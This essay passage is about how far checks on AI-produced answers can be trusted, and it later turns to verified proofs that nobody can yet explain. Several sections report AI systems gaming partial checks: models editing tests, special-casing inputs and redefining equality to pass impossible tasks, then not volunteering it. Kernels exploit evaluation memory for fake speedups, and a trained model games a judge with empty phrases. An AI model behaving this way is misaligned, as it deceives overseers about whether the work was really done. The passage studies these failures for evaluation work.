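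The possibility of a later use is a good reason to publish these results, but it doesn't show that they met their original aim. Any answer that passes a check might be useful later, including a routine that sorts correctly but slowly, so this possibility can't help anyone decide which search to fund. A later use also has to be demonstrated by its own measurements. The title of Fawzi and colleagues' paper calls the algorithms "faster", but the 47-product scheme is faster only in that it uses fewer multiplications. The schemes they tuned to particular chips are faster in running time. If a team reports only what the check measured, such as "48 products" or "fewer bins on these instances", its claim stays true whether or not anyone finds a use for the result.

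## When the check is only partial: tests, simulators and learned judges

Most of the work given to AI systems has no exact checker. A programmer who asks a model to repair a web application can run the application's tests, but they cover only some of the inputs that users will send. An engineer can time a program, and a language model can grade an argument. Each of these checks is partial, because it can accept an answer that fails the specification.

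Checkers can be ranked roughly by how exact they are:

1. A complete proof check covers every case by logic. Lean can confirm in this way that the square of every odd number is odd.
2. An exhaustive finite check tries every case that matters, such as the 13 orderings that settle whether AlphaDev's routine sorts three numbers.
3. A randomized check runs random tests and has a known limit on its false-accept rate. Freivalds' test, described below, checks in this way whether one matrix is the product of two others.
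4. A fixed test suite runs a candidate on inputs chosen in advance. Software projects use one to decide whether a bug fix works.
5. Measured or simulated performance is a number, such as a program's running time on a graphics chip (GPU) or the lift of a wing in a flow simulation.
6. A learned judge rates answers, as when a language model grades a proof written in ordinary English.

The first two checks are sound if the software that runs them is. The third is not sound, but running it longer makes its error as small as needed. People usually don't know the false-accept rates of the last three in advance. The order among those three is only approximate, since a good judge can be more reliable than a careless test suite.

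### How a small error rate adds up

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted answer is right. If p is again the share of candidates that are right, f the false-accept rate, and t the share of right candidates that the checker accepts, then

P(right, given accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When right answers are rare, as with the supposed disproofs of the Collatz conjecture, even a checker that seldom errs can accept more wrong answers than right ones. If 1 candidate in 10,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones, only about 9 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. With the same checker, 99.9 per cent would be right if half the candidates were. A checker's record on a benchmark full of good answers is therefore a poor guide to its reliability in a search for something rare.

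If a check passes each wrong candidate with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N wrong candidates passes is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at 1 in 1,000, this is about 10 per cent for 100 candidates, 63 per cent for 1,000 and almost 100 per cent for 10,000. To keep it below 1 per cent over a million wrong candidates, f has to be below about one in 100 million.

Both formulas treat f as a constant, which is reasonable if the candidates arrive at random. But an optimiser keeps the candidates that score well and produces more like them. If one kind of wrong answer always passes, the search may drift towards it, and the false-accept rate among the candidates it then produces can approach 1.

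### Fresh tests and fixed tests

The error bound of Freivalds' test still holds when an optimiser produced the answer being checked. Suppose a program outputs an n × n matrix C as the product of A and B. Computing AB in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The test instead draws a list r of n random bits, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. Each of these three products takes n² multiplications, and a correct C always passes.

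A wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, so that C passes when Dr = 0 for a random list r of bits. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is d·r_j plus terms that don't depend on r_j. Whatever the other bits are, at most one of the two values of r_j makes this total zero, so at least half of all lists expose the error. With k independent lists, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 2^−k, or about one in a trillion for k = 40. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, checking 40 lists takes 120 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute AB directly by the standard method.

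The bound holds for every wrong C, even one that an optimiser has constructed to pass the check, as long as the checker draws the list r after it receives C. Knowing earlier lists doesn't help, because the new ones are independent of them. With 40 fresh lists for each attempt, the chance that at least one of a million wrong attempts passes is below one in a million.

A checker that reuses its lists loses this protection. Suppose the right product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and the checker always uses the list (1, 1). It compares only the sum of each row, so a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 3) passes every time. Forty fixed lists impose 40 linear conditions on each row of the error, and infinitely many rows of 1,000 entries meet them. If the optimiser can also see how far Cr is from A(Br), it can reduce the difference step by step until a wrong answer passes.

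Fresh random tests work well here because every wrong answer fails at least half of the possible tests. Programs in general don't have this property. A program that is wrong on one input in a billion will pass a million random tests 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually let a coding model see and run the project's tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit such tests. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and alters the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, for example that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results for the same input. The instructions tell the models to follow the written task, to stop if the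 tests are faulty, and not to change the tests, so any pass is an exploit.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. None of these tasks could be passed honestly. Some models edited the test files. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return different answers to the same input. The figures overstate how often the same models would cheat on ordinary work, which can be done honestly.

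Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but left other ways to cheat. Letting models stop and call for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The strictest wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from over 85 per cent to 1 per cent, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33 per cent.

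Newer models still behave this way. *Truthgate* (2026) applies the LiveCodeBench version to three Claude 5.5 models. Every exploit that arose naturally was a special case written for the test, and cheating did not steadily rise or fall with the strength of the model. Each of four one-sentence notices cut the Sonnet model's cheating by 64 to 95 per cent, with no measurable loss of honest passes. The models admitted every case when asked but almost never volunteered it, so it helps to ask.

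A model can also submit correct code without solving the problem itself. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects whose developers have already published a fix. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that agents tried to use information that gave away the solution in 58.7 to 91.0 per cent of tasks on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, depending on the model. Telling the agents to work independently cut this to between 9.4 and 14.2 per cent. A copied fix still repairs the bug, but it is no evidence that the model could fix a new one.

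Other accepted patches are wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had vetted. A language model first wrote tests for the lines of code that each fix affects. It then wrote plausible but faulty fixes that the existing tests accepted, and new tests to catch them. The 30 leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78 per cent. The top system fell to fifth place, with its score dropping from 78.80 to 62.20 per cent.

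One task was to fix how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the correct fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

Because a language model wrote the stronger tests, some of them may reject correct fixes that differ from the official one. Yu and colleagues tried to remove such tests, using a vote of three models to decide which alternative fixes were equivalent. The true share of wrong patches may therefore be somewhat below a fifth, or above it if the new tests miss some errors. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports a manual study in which 36.4 per cent of the patches that were certainly wrong were wrong because they made extra changes to the program's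 behaviour, which tests written for the original bug can easily miss.

### Measured speed and simulated performance

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write and improve *kernels*, small programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs. The company reported that it had sped up 186 of 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. It put the median speedup at 1.52 times, but said that on a few operations the kernels ran at least 50 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software.

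Some of the largest gains were false. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reports that a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. In a statement printed by the news site Hackster in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised and promised a revision.

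Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a closely related exploit that its developers had seen in the benchmark. The scoring code reads a kernel's output from memory that it has used before. If the right answer is still there from the reference run, a kernel that does nothing will pass and also be extremely fast.

The replacement paper, now the only version on Sakana AI's project page, is Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Their new system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. They also show kernels that pass the old check with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. A few such kernels are enough to distort an average. For example, 195 tasks at 1.5 times and five at 65 times would average about 3.1.

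In a search for faster programs, the largest speedup is the most suspicious, because a program that skips the work saves more time than one that does it efficiently. Physical limits can expose some false speedups. If a chip can read 3 terabytes a second from its memory, a program that has to read 3 gigabytes needs at least a millisecond.

When a search picks the best of many noisy measurements, the winner's score tends to be too high, even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose that 1,000 programs are equally fast and that random noise changes each timing by about 2 per cent. The best timing will look about 6.5 per cent faster than average, although no program is actually faster. Timing the winner again removes this bias, just as fresh lists protect Freivalds' test. A simulator's errors, however, are the same on every run. A wing design that exploits a flaw in the simulated air will do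 equally well when the engineer repeats the simulation, and only a different model or a wind tunnel can expose the flaw.

### Language models as judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in learned judges when a training run collapsed. A language model was learning to answer questions, and a larger model rewarded each response that matched a reference answer. The model in training began to return only a stock opening phrase with no solution, and the judge kept rewarding it.

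Zhao and colleagues tested ten such empty responses on a range of judges. The weakest judges accepted some of them about 80 per cent of the time. On one benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 accepted fewer than 1 per cent on average, but on another, o1 accepted one phrase about 11 per cent of the time. Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict did not reliably help.

Zhao and colleagues retrained judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 truncated responses labelled as wrong, and the false-accept rates on the ten responses fell almost to zero. The retrained judges still agreed with people on ordinary answers. The ten responses were not in the training data, so the judges had not simply memorised them. But all ten were short and empty, and KataGo's history suggests that a better test of a repaired judge is a new search for answers it wrongly accepts.

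Grading a proof is harder than recognising an empty answer. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), human experts and an automatic grader marked 840 solutions by 14 models to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model's average grade from the experts was compared with its average from the automatic grader, and the two correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. This is good evidence that the grader can rank models, but averages hide mistakes in grading single solutions, and the paper recommends that people still check individual grades. A discovery is a single solution, so the correlation between averages is of little use in judging it.

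Agreement between judge and experts is weaker on individual proofs. *GTBench* (2026) compares a language-model judge with experts on proofs in graph theory, the study of networks. Cohen's kappa was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge seemed to have trouble with subtle errors about definitions.

Model graders err in both directions. *RefGrader* (2025) found that they gave too many marks to weak and partly correct competition proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) cites a study in which judges accepted over 96 per cent of right answers but rejected fewer than 25 per cent of wrong ones. In a university course described in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model was harsher than the human graders and often required more explicit steps. Two groups of human graders agreed on 86.67 per cent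 of the marks for solution quality, while the graduate assistants and the model agreed on 67.33 per cent. Lenient errors are more dangerous in a search, because a harsh judge only loses correct results.

Lean can supply the truth in such a comparison without human graders. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs, each with a proof that Lean accepts and a plausible wrong version. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the correct proof the higher score in 70.1 per cent of pairs. When it saw both proofs together, it chose the correct one in both orders for 59.8 per cent of pairs, where random guessing would give 25 per cent. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which was trained to write Lean proofs, managed 9.4 per cent, so skill at writing proofs doesn't guarantee skill at judging them. Newer models may do better, but Lean can already check whether a Lean proof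 is correct, so a learned judge isn't needed for that.

### What partial checks are still good for

A noisy reward can still train a model. Suppose that a judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and that a model answers correctly with probability q. Its average reward is

qt + (1 − q)f = f + (t − f)q.

If a judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and both rates stay constant, a model that is right more often gets more reward on average, and the judge's errors only slow training down. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed because the acceptance rate for wrong answers was not constant. On one benchmark, the judge accepted one stock phrase for about 70 per cent of the questions, so any model whose real attempts passed less often than that would get more reward by giving the phrase instead. The team running the training can look for a sudden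 change in the responses, which in this case shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

Fixed rules can also block known exploits. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model on the measured speed of its GPU kernels, found that exploits were common, and added strict rules against them. The share of correct kernels rose from 56 to 82 per cent in the paper's own tests.

Using several judges can reduce false accepts, but by less than multiplying their individual error rates would suggest. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared three cheap models with human experts on 1,000 graded Olympiad proofs. When all three models had to accept a proof, the experts had passed 85.5 per cent of the accepted proofs, compared with 74.4 per cent under a majority vote. The stricter rule also reduced the share of good proofs accepted from 91.2 to 77.7 per cent.

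His figures imply that the three models separately accepted about 10, 18 and 28 per cent of the proofs that the experts had failed. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept the same bad proof about 0.5 per cent of the time. The actual rate was about 7 per cent, fourteen times higher, so the judges tend to be fooled by the same proofs. (In some of these cases the experts may have been too strict.)

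The 85.5 per cent also depends on the mix of proofs, about a third of which were good. If only 1 in 10,000 were good and the error rates stayed the same, about one accepted proof in 900 would be good. Grayzel's judges could read a reference solution, which nobody has for an open problem, and he doesn't claim that his results extend to judging without one.

The safest use of a partial checker is as a filter in front of an exact one. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is right, and a fast judge accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge is nearly useless on its own, because only about one in 1,100 of the answers it accepts is right. But if an exact checker then tests those answers, it has to check only about a tenth of the candidates, and every answer that passes is right, though the judge will have discarded one right answer in ten.

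Lange and colleagues used judges in this way because compiling a kernel takes at least a minute. In each round, language models proposed eight kernels, three judges rated them, and the best four went on to a GPU. The judges for compilation, memory and numerical errors were right 82, 80 and 73 per cent of the time. Each figure comes from only 30 kernels and could easily be off by several points. The filter raised the share of kernels that passed the hardware test by up to 30 per cent. That test is also partial because it compares outputs only on chosen inputs, so it can't give the guarantee an exact checker would.

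A learned judge can also guide a search in which an exact checker makes the final decision. Lean gives the same zero to a proof that fails at the last step and to a hopeless attempt. Ulusan and colleagues hope that judges can reward partial progress, much as AlphaProof already does by estimating how many steps remain.

### Whether progress follows checkability

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can build up knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge for itself. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which tested its moves by searching ahead but did not check the human-tuned formula that scored the resulting positions. He considered it a strength of the backgammon program TD-Gammon that it improved its own scoring.

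The AI researcher Jason Wei states in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it gives a graded score. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five. He also suggests making tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or thorough tests in advance. Willison (2025) quotes a similar view from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calls a task's verifiability the best predictor of whether AI can learn it.

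The record supports much of this. AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch and the Lean provers all made quick progress on problems with fast checks. But the word "solvable" makes Wei's law hard to refute, since a defender can always say that an unsolved problem was too hard. Checkability is also not the only thing that matters, since AlphaProof did far better in number theory than in combinatorics with the same checker.

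Wei's fourth property raises a more serious difficulty, because a check that tracks quality well on ordinary answers may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. Wei points out that most popular benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved them, but Yu and colleagues' re-test shows that a high score on such a benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. A better test suite would probably restore the link between score and quality for many tasks, which makes writing the checker a large part of the work.

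For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a checker. *Beyond hill climbing* (Air Street Press, 2026) summarises a talk by Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind, who says that AlphaGo's move 37 came from a game with a clean reward, whereas in science the actual work is deciding what counts as progress. She suggests letting a language model judge which ideas people would find interesting, but calls this a stopgap. So Wei's law is a good guide to which scores will rise, but how much of the rise reflects real progress depends on how exact the checker is.

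### What a surprise is worth

The table applies Li's distinction between supported and unsupported claims to a surprising answer that has passed each kind of check.

| Check | What the pass supports | What it does not support | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof check | The formal statement is true, unless the checker has a fault | The statement says what people meant | Read the statement; for a famous claim, run a second checker |
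| Exhaustive finite check | The answer is right in every case on the list | The list is complete | Check the argument that no case is missing |
| Randomized check with fresh tests | The answer is right, apart from a known chance of error | Certainty | Run more tests if the search made many attempts |
| Fixed test suite | The answer works on those inputs | The answer works on others, or the system solved the task itself | Read the code and run tests that the search never saw |
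| Measured or simulated performance | The answer scored well under those conditions | The gain is real, especially if it is very large | Measure again, compare with physical limits, and test outside the simulator |
| Learned judge | The answer may be worth an expert's time | The answer is right | Send it to an exact checker, or to an expert if none exists |

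## Verified results that nobody can explain

Lean's check of a proof does not depend on whether anyone has read or understood it. The question of whether an unread proof gives mathematicians what they want is older than Lean.

### Proofs too long to read

In 1979, three years after Appel and Haken announced their computer proof of the four-colour theorem, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko published *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He held that a mathematical proof convinces mathematicians, can be written out in a formal system, and can be *surveyed*, meaning that a person can read it through and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians had to either give up the theorem or change what they meant by a proof, because they were now relying on something like an experiment.

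Tymoczko imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, first publishes proofs that others can follow and later announces theorems whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although people have better reasons to trust a computer.

Paul Teller replied to Thomas Tymoczko in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. In his view, the computer changed how proofs are checked but not the concept of proof. Lean has strengthened Teller's case, because anyone with a big enough computer can use it to check a file from a stranger, whereas the Martians in Tymoczko's thought experiment had to take Simon's word.

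The mathematician William Thurston thought that few people had seriously doubted the four-colour theorem. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he read the controversy over its computer proof as a sign that mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem is true. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and he offered his own early career as a warning. In the 1970s he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, but explained little of how he thought about them. Other mathematicians left the field, partly because they expected him to solve its remaining problems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his thinking, and that field grew.

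### Perfect chess without reasons

Chess has had verified answers without explanations for about forty years. An *endgame table* lists every position with a few given pieces, along with its result under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a won one. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

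The table also records how many moves each win takes, which makes it easy to check. From a position won in n moves, at least one move must lead to a position that the opponent loses in n − 1 more moves. From a lost position, every move must lead to a position marked as won for the opponent, in no more moves than the lost position's entry allows. A checker only has to look one move ahead from each position, and if every entry passes, the whole table is right.

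Some of the results contradicted experts. For over a century, players believed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops from a position that Kling and Horwitz had published in 1851. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops win, in at most 66 moves. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position in which king, queen and knight need 517 moves to force mate or a winning capture against king, rook, bishop and knight. (In a tournament that position is a draw, because either player can claim one after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The table follows a specification without that rule.)

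The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through an earlier record of more than 200 moves and wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. The English grandmaster John Nunn had more success with shorter endings. He studied the five-piece tables and wrote several books of advice that people can use at the board, including advice on two bishops against a knight. But nobody has produced a comparable guide to the 517-move win.

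In one sense, such a win has a short explanation, because the rules of chess and the method for building the table fit in a small program, and together they determine every move. But a player can't run that program in their head, so it doesn't help them. A useful explanation has to be both short and quick to apply, and nothing guarantees that one exists for every true statement.

### The Riemann hypothesis

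The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the conjecture is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard smooth estimate by less than √x · log x / (8π), for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to 10^12, and the bound would put the estimate within 1.1 million of the exact count.

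On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published no paper, but he released 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. The files also prove the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

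The checks took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the release met four criteria for such claims. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors and got the same exported proof. To confirm that the files proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two tools compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem.

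To check the proof, they ran the export through Lean's official kernel and several others written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Given the summer's kernel faults, these proofs are a useful supplement to agreement between kernels.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules, the five main theorems use Lean's three usual axioms, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations they depend on. That is probably more checking than any other theorem received on its first day.

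### What Alpöge could and could not explain

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge used a known strategy, adapting Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous statement in an easier setting. To find an upper bound on the number N of solutions of an equation, Stepanov constructed a non-zero polynomial that has every solution as a root many times over. A non-zero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so if each solution counts at least m times, N is at most D/m. For example, if D is 1,000 and m is 10, there are at most 100 solutions.

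Derivatives show whether a root repeats. For example, (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at x = 2. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge needed a substitute. He says that he found one in a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the finished proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. A non-zero whole number divisible by 2^10 must be at least 1,024, so a whole number that is divisible by 2^10 but smaller than 1,024 must be zero. The proof uses a similar conflict with far more complicated objects.

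In a footnote, Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense". Specialists agreed, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. A year or two earlier, a note like that would have been a good reason to ignore the claim. Here the exact check outweighed the note's flaws, as it should under the argument for taking strange answers seriously.

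The proof's length, 17 million lines, was a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers found the final argument used about 6.6 per cent of the original, and the rest built tools for it. Only one file had comments. A program that deleted unused code could remove at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

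Rewriting worked much better, and Lean could recheck each attempt. On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers, again with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines with extensive notes for human readers, and a compact version of about 76,000 lines. The compact version compiles in an hour or two on a 12-core computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein had finished checking the compact version by 26 November and that his tools found no errors.

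Jay estimates that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Jay scaled this down from a figure of 250,000 pages for the whole proof, but Alpöge said on 23 November that the larger figure had been a joke. Two written accounts have since come to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, so the estimate may be about right anyway.

### Explanations and objections since

Rubinstein's own exposition is the clearest measure of how much people understood in the first days. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and covers only the original Riemann hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from two estimates that it proves and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof shows that the conclusion is true, but the exposition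 does not yet give readers a complete argument for it.

Longer accounts go further, but Root.cz reports that AI systems did much of the work on the 1,687-page and 1,155-page versions and that no independent person has fully reviewed them. Rubinstein also used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write his. These accounts can go wrong in the same way as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, which contained steps that its Lean proof did not confirm. By the end of November, critics had questioned terminology and technique, but nobody had documented a serious error in the proof itself.

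On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to Dedekind zeta functions of two families of number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that its Lean files compile and add three axioms, each standing for a theorem in the literature. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems. If they do, people and machines will have extended the proof before anyone could fully explain it.

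Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a press report quoted at length in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on the problem for almost twelve years without AI, partly because he feared that a model might reuse his ideas without credit. Masullo released his own unfinished draft, about 900 pages long, on the same day that Claude's proof was released. Conrad considers the draft credible and free of major gaps, and says it takes a completely different approach. If Masullo's proof holds up, mathematicians may have a human explanation of the theorem that doesn't depend on decoding Claude's.

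On the day of the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and at least two years' wait after publication, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A prize before late 2028 is therefore very unlikely. The one earlier award suggests that someone other than a proof's author could write the explanation. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote full accounts, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he declined it.

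### Fermat's Last Theorem and the October manuscripts

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which became public in September 2026, is almost the reverse case. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, along with a joint paper with Richard Taylor, and number theorists have studied and extended their method ever since. Kevin Buzzard has led a project since 2024 to translate a proof into Lean, and he expected the work to take years.

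Anthropic says that Claude, working largely on its own, finished the Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Without generated boilerplate, the proof has about 10.5 million lines. Buzzard called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" but also said that it taught mathematics nothing. Both remarks are fair. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and why, so the Lean proof could add only certainty, and few experts still had doubts. It did show that a machine could formalize a very large body of known mathematics, which made the Riemann release two months later believable.

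OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was harder to absorb because of its size, and sources differ on the count. The Next Web reported 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI counted 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) mentions 377 results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

The hundreds of manuscripts list "OpenAI" as their author and name no people, so a reader who gets stuck has no named person to ask. David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden, told Quanta that an author traditionally has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for mistakes and can answer further questions, and that a language model can't fill all of these roles.

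Human experts did work through one of them, the proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. This weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis says that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it. The proof relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed. Within two weeks, they and others had begun to explain it. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

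That speed was probably due to the proof's familiar ingredients, since the people who had invented some of them were available to read it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that researchers had toyed with many of the ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different. If he is right, that proof will take longer to explain.

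### When understanding followed

The unit distance result of May 2026 shows how quickly people can learn from a machine's answer. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a suitably scaled grid gives a number that grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's counterexample refutes this by giving, for some fixed ε > 0, arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

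A person could have found the counterexample with unusual patience. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, even mathematicians who doubted the conjecture were unlikely to follow such a tedious path with no early sign of success. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without becoming overwhelmed. The construction drew on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. Within about a week of the announcement, it had also inspired a human proof about sums and products, an area that studies how many different numbers result from adding or multiplying the members of a set in pairs.

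This case was favourable because OpenAI published an argument in ordinary mathematical language and nine mathematicians studied it before the announcement. Even so, several of the experts OpenAI consulted said a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample, although this counterexample did introduce a method.

Terence Tao's work with AlphaEvolve took longer but is easier to trace. A Nikodym set, like a Kakeya set, is a set of points containing most of certain lines, and mathematicians try to make it small. In a space of d dimensions over a number system with q elements, a random construction can leave out about (d − 1)q^(d−1) log q points. In *New Nikodym Set Constructions over Finite Fields* (2025), Tao raised the factor d − 1 to (d − 2)/log 2 + 1 for odd q, which is an increase from 2 to about 2.44 in three dimensions. He credits AlphaEvolve and Deep Think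 with the initial ideas and says the final proofs are entirely human. A second paper, on inequalities about sums and differences, grew out of AlphaEvolve's numerical experiments. Tao explained the machine's output and then proved more than it had found.

Chess players have learned directly from a program's moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts inside AlphaZero. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and kept only those that were largely absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and tried new positions of the same kind.

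All four grandmasters did better on the new positions. The experiment had no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The grandmasters learned from examples of an idea that nobody had put into words, and they could apply it beyond those examples without having an explanation of it.

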